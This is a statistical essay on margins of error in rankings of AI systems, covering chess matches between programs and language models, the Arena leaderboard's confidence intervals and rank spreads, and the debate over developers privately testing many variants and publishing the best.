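The best-known matches between chess programs were much shorter than a typical Fishtest run, but they did not need to be long. In 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish in a 100-game match. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, it won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. With the correction for draws, the results are:

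| Match | Score | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 100 games | 64.0% | 100 | 67 to 133 |
| 2018, 1,000 games | 57.5% | 52 | 44 to 60 |

Each match was long enough to show that AlphaZero was the stronger program under its conditions. The 2018 interval is about a quarter as wide as the earlier one. Ten times as many games would normally make it about a third as wide, but it narrowed further because the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%.

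The two intervals do not overlap, and the 48-point gap between the estimates is 2.7 standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The matches were also played under different conditions. In 2017, Stockfish had one minute per move and 1 gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions. Critics objected that this handicapped it, and in 2018 it had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and 32 gigabytes. A thousand more games under the 2017 conditions would have given a more precise estimate of the 100-point lead, but would not have shown how much of it came from those conditions. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) notes that DeepMind never made AlphaZero available to the public, so other researchers couldn't extend the match.

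### Kaggle's knockout and its ranking

Games between language models take longer and every move costs money, so far fewer are played. In August 2025, Kaggle opened Game Arena with a three-day knockout chess exhibition for eight models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had up to four games, and 2½ points were enough to advance.

Four games are too few to separate models of similar strength. Without draws, a model that is 100 Elo points stronger than its opponent has these chances:

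| Length of match | Wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 games | 55% | 32% | 14% |
| 10 games | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 40 games | 95% | 2% | 2% |

The stronger model thus fails to win a four-game match about 45% of the time. If one more game settles a tie, it advances in 75% of matches. A model rated 100 points above each of the seven others would have to advance three times in a row to win the tournament, which would happen only 42% of the time.

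The actual matches were mostly one-sided. All four quarter-finals ended 4–0 (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*). OpenAI's o3 then beat o4-mini 4–0 in the semi-final and xAI's Grok 4 by the same score in the final (Chessdom, *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*). By Wilson's interval, a single 4–0 win shows only that the winner is at least 7 Elo points stronger. But equal opponents would finish 4–0 in one match out of eight, and six of the eight matches here ended that way, so most of the gaps in strength were probably large.

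The exception was the semi-final between Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* reports that Grok won 3–2 after an Armageddon game, a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black. That one extra game decided which of the two played in the final. Gemini then won the match for third place by 3½ to ½.

Kaggle based its final ranking on an all-play-all tournament rather than the knockout. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* called the knockout an exhibition and said the all-play-all would have over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Kaggle later described the all-play-all as "40+ matches per pairing", in a statement quoted by Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). Most of these games took place without an audience.

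The two orders agree at the top. Chessdom estimates o3's human rating at 1686 and Grok 4's at 1395. A less reliable source, Tontuf Techies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), puts Gemini 2.5 Pro third with 1343, but it rates o3 at 2500, which contradicts Chessdom. If o3's lower rating is right and gaps on this scale predict results between the models, o3 had an 88% chance of winning a four-game match against Grok outright. Grok had a 43% chance of beating Gemini in such a match and a 36% chance of tying. The knockout therefore gave good evidence about first place but very little about second.

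Playing 40 games per pair greatly reduces the error, but it remains sizeable. Tontuf Techies lists ten models. If all ten were equally strong and played 40 decisive games per pair, the 95% margin on the difference between any two ratings would be ±48 points, or ±30 with 100 games per pair. The 52-point gap between Grok and Gemini is therefore close to the smallest the ranking could detect.

Kaggle has since added newer models and other games. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Elo ratings in chess. On March 31, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first in Four in a Row with 676.1 and GPT-5.4 second with 585.38. The digest gave no margins of error, although the decimal places suggest great precision. For two closely matched models, the 95% margin of error on the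 difference between their ratings is about 91 points after 56 decisive games, which is as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead.

### Intervals from a handful of games

A separate chess ranking does publish its intervals, and it includes models released in November 2026. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has language models play one another and chess engines whose ratings it holds fixed, and it calculates the models' ratings with Glicko-2. Some of its highest-rated entries, which are models at a particular level of reasoning effort, are:

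| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 13 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 18 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 10 | 2150 | 1925 to 2374 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 1 | 2101 | 1627 to 2574 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 |

The top entry's interval overlaps with those of 16 other entries, so a rank spread based on overlap would run from 1 to 17. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 65 points, with a margin of error of about 291 points if the errors are independent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a lower rating at high effort than at low effort, but this is weak evidence that it plays worse at high effort because the high-effort rating comes from a single lost game.

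ChessBenchLLM gives cost as the reason for the small samples. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort costs about $0.35 per game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort about $3.95. Reducing the margin of error on their rating difference to 65 points would take about 110 decisive games and $470. Reducing it to 5 points, which is not unusually small by the standards of Stockfish's developers, would take 18,500 games and about $80,000.

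The intervals for the models with the most games are probably too wide. Every model with 136 or more games has a rating deviation of 45 points, and so a margin of ±88, including one with 392 games. If a model's weights are fixed, the error should keep shrinking as it plays more games. After 392 even games against opponents with known ratings, the margin would be about ±34.

### MathDuels and ranks among 19 models

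Two studies from 2026 had enough results to calculate intervals for whole groups of language models. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. Each attempt counts as a game between a model and a problem, which the model wins by solving the problem. A Bradley-Terry fit rates both the models and the problems. A model's final rating is the average of its solver rating and the mean difficulty of the problems it wrote.

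Removing 11 faulty problems left 559 problems and 10,062 attempts. The bootstrapped 95% intervals still extended about 40 to 100 points on either side of the ratings. This is partly because all the models solved the same 39% of the problems, and those attempts provide no evidence about which solver is better. Also, half of each model's rating depends on only the 30 or so problems it wrote. Halving the intervals would therefore take roughly 120 problems per model.

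Xu and colleagues calculated each model's best and worst possible rank by checking which intervals overlap. The average distance between the two was 5.05 places, so a typical model could hold any of about six ranks. The uncertainty was largest in the middle of the list:

| Published rank and model | Rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1919 | 1856 to 2000 | 1–2 |
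| 2. GPT-5.4 | 1870 | 1798 to 1975 | 1–3 |
| 3. GPT-5.2 | 1737 | 1675 to 1807 | 2–6 |
| 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1593 | 1533 to 1658 | 4–12 |
| 19. Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1245 | 1178 to 1303 | 16–19 |

The overlap rule makes some of these ranges wider than necessary. GPT-5.4's range includes third place only because its interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's by 9 points. It leads GPT-5.2 by 133 points, and the margin on the difference is about 100 if the errors are independent, so a test of that pair alone would put GPT-5.4 ahead. The top two are much harder to separate. Their order also depends on weighting writing and solving equally, since GPT-5.4 had the higher rating as a solver.

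### Spyfall and the cost of splitting the games

*Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with fewer models. In the party game Spyfall, every player except the spy knows a secret place or food. The spy tries to work out the secret from the other players' questions and answers, while they try to identify the spy. One language model played the spy and four copies of another played the rest. Six models played 600 matches per pair, or 9,000 in total, divided among ten scenarios in English, Indonesian, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic.

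Each rating had a 95% margin of 11 to 13 points over all the matches. Within a single scenario, the margins were 32 to 57 points, about three times as wide for most models. This fits the square-root rule, because each scenario had a tenth of the matches and √10 is about 3.2.

The wider margins make some of the study's comparisons doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash overall, 1136 to 1107, and the 29-point lead exceeds the margin of about 17 points on the difference. Wibowo and colleagues add that Flash outperformed Pro on Indonesian and Chinese food, but Flash's leads there were 23 and 14 points, with margins between 55 and 60, so luck could easily have reversed the order in both scenarios. Pro's lead exceeded the margin in only two of the ten scenarios, generic places in Chinese and local places in Indonesia.

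The order of third and fourth place is uncertain even with all the matches included. Qwen3-30B finished 13 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B, with a margin of error of about 18 points. But it won slightly less than 47% of their 600 direct matches, which Wibowo and colleagues describe as an unfavourable matchup for Qwen. That figure has a margin of error of 4 percentage points, so the two models could be evenly matched.

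Sampling error can't plausibly explain some of the differences between scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B had a rating of 869 for generic places in English and 638 for local places in Egyptian Arabic, a fall of 231 points relative to the other five models. Its overall rating of 771 is an average over the ten scenarios that the researchers chose. More matches in those scenarios would make the average more precise, but it would still be a poor guide to how the model compares with the others in either language.

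## Error bars on the Arena leaderboard of language models

Arena has far more results than any of these tournaments. According to Arena (2026), its text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google. Four days and about 50,000 votes earlier, the lead was 5 points (Arena, 2026), and each of the two ratings has since moved by one point. Arena's overview page shows the lead without a margin of error, and only the full table gives the margins.

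### How Arena calculates its ratings

Arena replaced its running Elo ratings with a Bradley-Terry fit in 2023. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that, of the two, only the fitted score converges to a model's true strength, if the model has one.

LMArena, the company that now runs the site, has published its current software as *Arena-Rank*. LMArena describes two changes that affect the margins of error. The software now calculates confidence intervals with a formula, whereas the older public code resampled the votes. It also reweights the votes, which LMArena says ensures fair treatment of models with fewer battles.

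An example in the release gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.29, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 6.46, the margin shown. These are therefore ordinary 95% intervals for each model separately, not adjusted for the number of models on the list.

In January 2026, Arena also rebuilt its data processing so that its filters apply more consistently to all votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The order of the models hardly changed, but Arena warned that scores based on few votes might change more.

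Arena made a larger change on 12 May, when it began counting votes from battles that had started as direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model. Since March it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The resulting votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation.

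Arena corrects for both biases when it fits the Bradley-Terry model. Without a correction, the log-odds that A beats B are θ_A − θ_B. Arena adds a term for each bias and estimates these terms and the ratings together from the votes. The same method could correct chess ratings for the first-move advantage.

The additional votes narrow the intervals but also change what the ratings measure. Prompts in direct chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena also drops the battles that visitors skip, so every vote from this source is decisive. Arena expected scores to shift slightly as it added the votes from March to May.

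### Is the leader really ahead?

Arena's full table from mid-November 2026 includes these entries:

| Place | Developer | Rating and 95% margin | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 23 | OpenAI | 1485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13–34 |
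| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, 4 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in second. That lead corresponds to an expected score of 50.6%, so Carbon should win about 506 of every 1,000 votes between them, counting each tie as half a win.

If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points, and the 95% interval for Carbon's lead runs from −7 to +15. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the lead is 0.7 standard errors, which gives Carbon about a 76% chance of really being ahead.

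That figure is based on the assumption that every possible gap was equally probable beforehand. If true gaps between two leading models are typically about 5 points, the chance falls to 68%. By 22 November the lead had grown to 7 points, which would put the chance at 89% under the original assumption and with the same margins.

Most of the uncertainty comes from Carbon's small number of votes. Even if Argon's rating were known exactly, the margin on the difference would still be 10 points. Each model would need about 58,000 votes to reduce the margin on the difference to 4 points, by the formula for even matches, 681/√n.

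Third place is clearer. Carbon leads Meta's model by 15 points, with a margin of error of 11.7 on the difference, so a test of that pair alone would favour Carbon, even though their individual intervals overlap by about a point.

### How the rank spread works

Arena gives each model a raw rank, which is its place when the models are sorted by rating, and a rank spread, which depends on all the confidence intervals. The rule for the spread is

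best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

(Arena's wording leaves out "other", but the published spreads fit the rule only if a model is left out of its own count.) A model's best rank is the one it would have if its true rating were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the one it would have in the reverse case.

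The 24th entry is a new Moonshot model with 3,995 votes, released under the Kimi K3.1 Pro licence. Its interval runs from 1475 to 1495. Eight models have lower limits above 1495, so its best rank is 9. In the rounded figures, 48 other models have upper limits above 1475, and one more, at 1471 ± 4, reaches exactly 1475. Counting that model too gives the published worst rank of 50.

OpenAI's model in 23rd place has the same rating but 11 times as many votes. Its margin is ±4 instead of ±10, and its spread covers 22 places instead of 42. The spread is still wide despite almost 44,000 votes because the models around it have such similar ratings. 23rd place and 50th are 14 points apart, or about half a point per place. Even the leader's 39-point advantage over 20th place corresponds to an expected score of only 56%.

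Arena also tells readers that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This makes ties much more common than the intervals justify. The first model has a spread of 1–3 and the eighth a spread of 3–14, so they would count as tied because both spreads include third place. But their ratings are 25 points apart, and their intervals are separated by 11 points.

In other respects the overlap rule is too lenient. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rating, so about 21 of the 427 intervals should miss it, even if every assumption behind them holds. The rule's threshold is 2.77 standard errors, whereas a Bonferroni correction for all 90,951 pairs would require about 5. The spreads are a useful summary of the margins, but they do not give 95% confidence in the ranks.

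### Smaller categories

Arena also ranks the models on particular kinds of prompts, and these rankings use only some of the votes. In one subcategory, the same two Google models lead, with scores of 1564 ± 25 from 605 votes and 1545 ± 12 from 2,927. The gap between them here is 19 points, with a margin of error of almost 28, so the interval runs from −9 to +47. The leader has about a 91% chance of really being ahead, under the same assumptions that gave 76% in the main table.

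The leader has about a seventh of its votes in this subcategory, which should make the margin 2.7 times as wide; the published margin is 2.5 times as wide. The Moonshot model has 572 votes there and a rank spread of 9–110, so it might be among the ten best models in the category or outside the best hundred.

### Published margins and the formula

The formula for even matches works surprisingly well for models with up to about 20,000 votes. For models with more votes, it usually gives a smaller margin than Arena does:

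| Votes | 681/√votes | The same with 24% ties | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,273 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 20,779 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 64,260 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 132,181 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 153,897 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 156,876 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4 |

The third column corrects for ties. Arena also publishes the table without ties, which lowers the leader's votes from 4,273 to 3,309 and the runner-up's from 20,779 to 15,792, so ties make up 23% and 24% of their votes. With the correction, the published margins are larger than the formula's in every row, so the uncorrected formula's close agreement near 4,000 and 20,000 votes is partly a coincidence. In the table without ties, which needs no correction, the leader's margin is 13 points and the formula gives 11.8.

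Rounding can't explain the larger discrepancies, since a published 4 means a value of at least 3.5. Arena does not explain them, so any explanation is an inference.

The reweighting is the most likely explanation. When some votes count more than others, the rating is less precise than it would be with the same number of equally weighted votes. Suppose a model has 60,000 votes, and 10,000 of them count five times as much as the rest. The effective number of votes is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 100,000² / 300,000, or about 33,000. The margin then rises from 2.8 to 3.7 points. A published margin of 4 corresponds to about 29,000 equally weighted votes, less than half of the 64,260 in the table.

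Differences in weighting might also explain why two models with almost the same number of votes have margins of 2 and 4. The model with the wider margin is an older Meta model under the Llama 3 licence. Many of its battles were probably against models that have since left the site, so comparing it with today's models would depend more on indirect links through chains of opponents.

Another possible reason is error that all the ratings share, for example from the choice of zero or the extra terms in the fit. This can explain only part of the difference, because the model with 153,897 votes has a margin of ±2, so the shared margin can be at most about 2 points. That would raise the 2.3 in the third row to 3.1, but not to 3.5.

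One-sided battles also widen the intervals, but not by enough to double the Llama model's margin of error. That would require opponents about 460 points stronger on average, and the top-ranked model is only 249 points ahead of it.

The square-root rule underestimates the margins for models with many votes. If two models each have about 64,000 votes and a published margin of ±4 points, the margin on the difference between their ratings is ±5.7 points. Carbon's 4-point lead would still be inconclusive with that many votes.

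### Choosing the best of several variants

A confidence interval also assumes that nobody looked at the result before deciding whether to publish it. Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under invented names. A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one will tend to choose a variant whose score was raised by luck.

Suppose all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent. One variant's rating is too high as often as it is too low, but the highest of several ratings is usually too high. Its average error equals the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution:

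| Equal variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Average gain with a standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

Arena's models typically have a margin of about ±10 points after 4,000 votes, which corresponds to a standard error of 5 points. The gain rises slowly with the number of variants, so most of it comes from the first ten. Ten points is small compared with the gap of more than 200 points between the leader and the 300th model, but in the November table it would move a model at 1475 from 40th place to about 24th.

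In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 5 points and the standard error is also 5, the winner's measured rating is on average 10.9 points above the average variant. Half of this gain comes from choosing a better model and half from luck. Collecting more votes before choosing reduces the gain from luck and increases the real gain.

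This selection does not affect votes cast after the choice. If Arena combines them with the earlier votes, the error from luck shrinks in proportion to the earlier votes' share of the total. With 27 equal variants, 2,000 votes each and no ties, the winner's rating starts about 15.5 points too high. The excess falls to 7.8 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.6 after 18,000. Using only the new votes would remove the excess immediately, but the interval would be wider at first.

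### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much private testing took place. They combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models. From January to March 2025 they also collected battles from the site and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main site. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

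Both sides have a stake in the outcome of the dispute. Arena was defending its own ranking, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclosed this in the paper.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names to measure the effect of luck. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

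LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the two intervals overlap, so the copies differ by no more than the expected noise. The margin on the difference is about 30 points, and two identical models would finish at least 17 points apart in 27% of such tests. But Singh and colleagues' main argument still holds, because a developer can benefit from noise by publishing the higher score. With two copies and these margins, the average benefit is about 6 points.

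They also submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34, so the versions probably did differ in quality. Choosing the higher-scoring one would then have been partly luck and partly legitimate model selection.

The sharpest disagreement was about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest score. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because more variants should produce a larger gain.

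*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying Arena's reply, argues that the simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on the width chosen for the curve. Singh and colleagues describe simulating individual battles and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to them, so the two sides may have been discussing different versions of the simulation.

The objection about the width holds in either case. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would produce that spread if each variant had fewer than 200 votes, but the note says that models on Arena have 3,000 or more. With that many votes, most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. The note also distinguishes luck from real differences, and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of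 a benchmark's purpose.

In LMArena's own simulation of identical models, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation behind the table above gives 14 points for the same case, or 12 with a correction for ties, so LMArena's figure is plausible. The note calls this gain "negligible", but that depends on the use. An 11-point gain hardly changes how often people are expected to prefer a model, but it is almost three times the leader's advantage over second place in the November table.

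As LMArena also says, the bias disappears in the long run as new votes arrive, but a new model gets most of its publicity when it first appears on the list. Before its reply, LMArena had published the scores of privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In the reply, it promised to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer with ten equal variants would not have received the label, even though picking the highest-scoring one at 2,000 votes would have raised the score by about 12 points on average.

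The published description of the rule that Arena introduced in September 2025 gives no such threshold. Any model that was tested anonymously and then released has a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes, but the tag does not correct the model's score.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and setting a public limit on private tests, for example three at a time. Even publishing only the number of variants would let readers estimate how much of a score might be luck.

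### Unequal numbers of votes

Singh and colleagues also found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. At those rates, the Google or OpenAI model collects about ten times as many votes per day as the Reka model, so its margin of error is about a third as wide.

LMSYS had designed its sampling algorithms to estimate the ranking with as few votes as possible. Singh and colleagues recommended returning to that approach, which favours models whose ratings are still uncertain. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This also narrows the intervals for the top models, whose ranking matters most to readers, but it leaves other models with wide intervals for longer.

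Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about the share of votes for open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues estimated that open-weight models received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models another 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the correct share at 40.9%, which is close to that total.

More battles also give a developer more examples of what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment did not measure human votes.

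### Several copies on the public list

Luck can help a developer even without private testing. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who put several copies of one model on the public list, where every score is visible. The developer benefits because people mostly notice its highest-ranked model. If 20 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 24, or about 21%.

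Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. An extra copy also changes the other ratings, because it gives every model another opponent, but they proved that this effect becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows. With enough models and votes, a copy helps any developer that has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking it cares about.

They then simulated votes using Arena's ratings of 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The benefit was largest in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as coding, and for models with many similarly rated competitors. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the gains came entirely from sampling error.

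Their remedy requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. Arena would cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1508 and copy 2 scores 1515, copy 2 drops to 1508. If the scores are reversed, neither changes. The developer's best score is always copy 1's, so adding copy 2 brings almost no advantage. Arena would not need to identify which models are copies.

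The method depends on developers knowing which of their models is better and being willing to say so. A developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might rank the open one first, to protect its chance of leading the ranking of open models. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a version that applies a developer's order only to models whose confidence intervals overlap, so the order no longer matters once there are enough votes to separate them. They also think private testing can help developers put their own models in the right order. Luck in the private tests can't raise the public score as long as that score uses only votes cast after release.

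## Errors that more votes do not remove

Hays and colleagues used simulated votes, and with enough of them the ratings would have been right. This may not hold for real votes, because some people vote dozens of times and one score per model may not reproduce all the win rates, whoever votes. The usual confidence interval does not account for the resulting errors, so it keeps narrowing as votes arrive even if they do not shrink.

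### Many votes from one person

Someone who likes short answers will tend to favour the same models every time, so twenty votes from that person are weaker evidence than one vote each from twenty people. If everyone casts m votes and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, n votes are worth only

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose people compare A and B repeatedly, without ties, and ρ is 0.1. For two evenly matched models, this means that the share of votes a person gives to A typically differs by about 16 percentage points from the average share. The margins on the rating difference are then:

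| People | Votes each | Total votes | Effective votes | Usual 95% margin | Margin with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 3,450 | ±6.8 | ±11.6 |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 4,790 | ±2.2 | ±9.8 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 34,500 | ±2.2 | ±3.7 |

Collecting ten times as many votes from the same 500 people barely reduces the margin of error, because their votes can never carry more information than 500/0.1, or 5,000, independent votes. The margin does shrink by the usual factor of √10 if ten times as many people vote.

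One can estimate the wider margin from real data by bootstrapping people instead of votes, keeping all of a person's votes together in each resample. The sandwich method has a similar version, which sums each person's differences between actual and predicted scores before squaring them. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) includes this version in its design for a site where people compare AI agents on computer tasks.

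Both methods need a record of who cast each vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French government's chatbot comparison site Compar:IA, computes its main confidence intervals by resampling individual battles. It also resamples whole weeks to check for changes over time, but notes that this does not replace clustering by user.

Votes on the same prompt can also be correlated. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals from four language models in 200 sets of related literature. The four proposals in each set formed six pairs, for a total of 1,200. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals around the Elo ratings by 11% to 27%, depending on the model. The largest increase was for GLM-5, whose margin rose from about ±21 to ±27 Elo points. The 1,200 pairs therefore gave only as much precision as about 740 to 970 independent pairs would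 have. The order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### Deleting two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Their main data set was an older public release of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, in which two preview versions of GPT-4 held the first two places. Removing just two votes, about 0.0035% of the total, made them swap places.

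Testing every possible pair of votes would take about 1.65 billion refits, so the method uses a shortcut. It estimates how much the gap between two models would change if a given vote were missing. If the other ratings stay fixed, removing one of A's battles changes A's rating by about

s × (p − y) / I

where y is A's actual score in that battle, p is its expected score, and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of A's battles. When A has an expected score of 0.9, removing a loss raises its rating nine times as much as removing a win lowers it. Surprising losses to weak models are therefore the most influential votes.

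The program starts with the closest pair of models on either side of the boundary, such as those in first and second place. It removes the votes with the largest estimated effect, refits all the ratings and checks whether the order has changed. The refit confirms every change the program reports, but the program can miss others, especially when several votes matter only in combination. The check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

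The two votes it found were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. Removing them moves GPT-4-0125-preview from second place to first. (The paper is inconsistent about which preview led; this is the version that fits the votes.) Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it picked GPT-4's in both cases.

The two models were practically tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the top model changed in 23 of 100 trials. A random 1% deletion typically moves a rating difference by a tenth of its standard error, so the lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors, which gives the leader a 53% chance of being the better model. The ordinary interval for the difference would have extended almost equally far on both sides of zero, so the two-vote flip adds little information.

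Their other results also point to close competition rather than a fault peculiar to chatbot votes. After excluding all battles involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. The most robust human-judged ranking was MT-bench, where mostly graduate students compared six models on 80 prepared questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert voters and better questions may explain this, although a larger gap between the top two models would have the same effect.

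To address the objection about wide intervals, the study repeated the test with each model's best possible rank, based on bootstrap intervals. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes, about 0.05%, let another model into the group sharing first place. But a group defined by overlapping intervals also has a boundary, so a small change in the votes can bring in a model that was just outside it.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the two checks measure different things. An interval measures sampling error and usually assumes that votes are independent. The deletion test shows whether a conclusion from one fixed set of votes depends on very few of them, and it doesn't require independence. They add that a result can be statistically significant and still fail the deletion test.

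Erasing a lead by deleting a small percentage of votes is less worrying than it looks, because that percentage shrinks as votes accumulate, even when the evidence is equally strong. In a direct match of n decisive votes, a lead that is just significant at the 5% level amounts to about 1.96√n more wins than losses, and deleting that many wins erases it. This is 470 votes out of 57,477, or 0.8%, but 1,960 out of a million, or 0.2%. A true 5-point Elo lead produces an average surplus of 1.4 wins per 100 votes, so deleting about 1.4% of the votes will erase it however many people vote.

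The deletion test is more useful for finding votes to check for problems such as carelessness or manipulation. Deleting votes because they look wrong would be risky, since a search that starts from the second-placed model's losses will find that model's unlucky votes but not its lucky ones.

### Votes between related models

Careful, independent votes can still produce wrong predictions if one score per model can't describe them. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's results against B and B's results against C determine how often A should beat C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

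Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, but their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%. Those rates correspond to Elo leads of 105 and 73 points. The direct lead has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so chance in those battles can't explain the gap.

To measure the effect across all pairs, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the model:

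log-odds that i beats j = k × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relatives. With k = 1.37, a 55% prediction becomes 57%, and a 70% prediction becomes 76%. They fitted the main version without ties, to 1.14 million votes:

| Relation | Multiplier | 95% interval | Ties as half wins | Newer votes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
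| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

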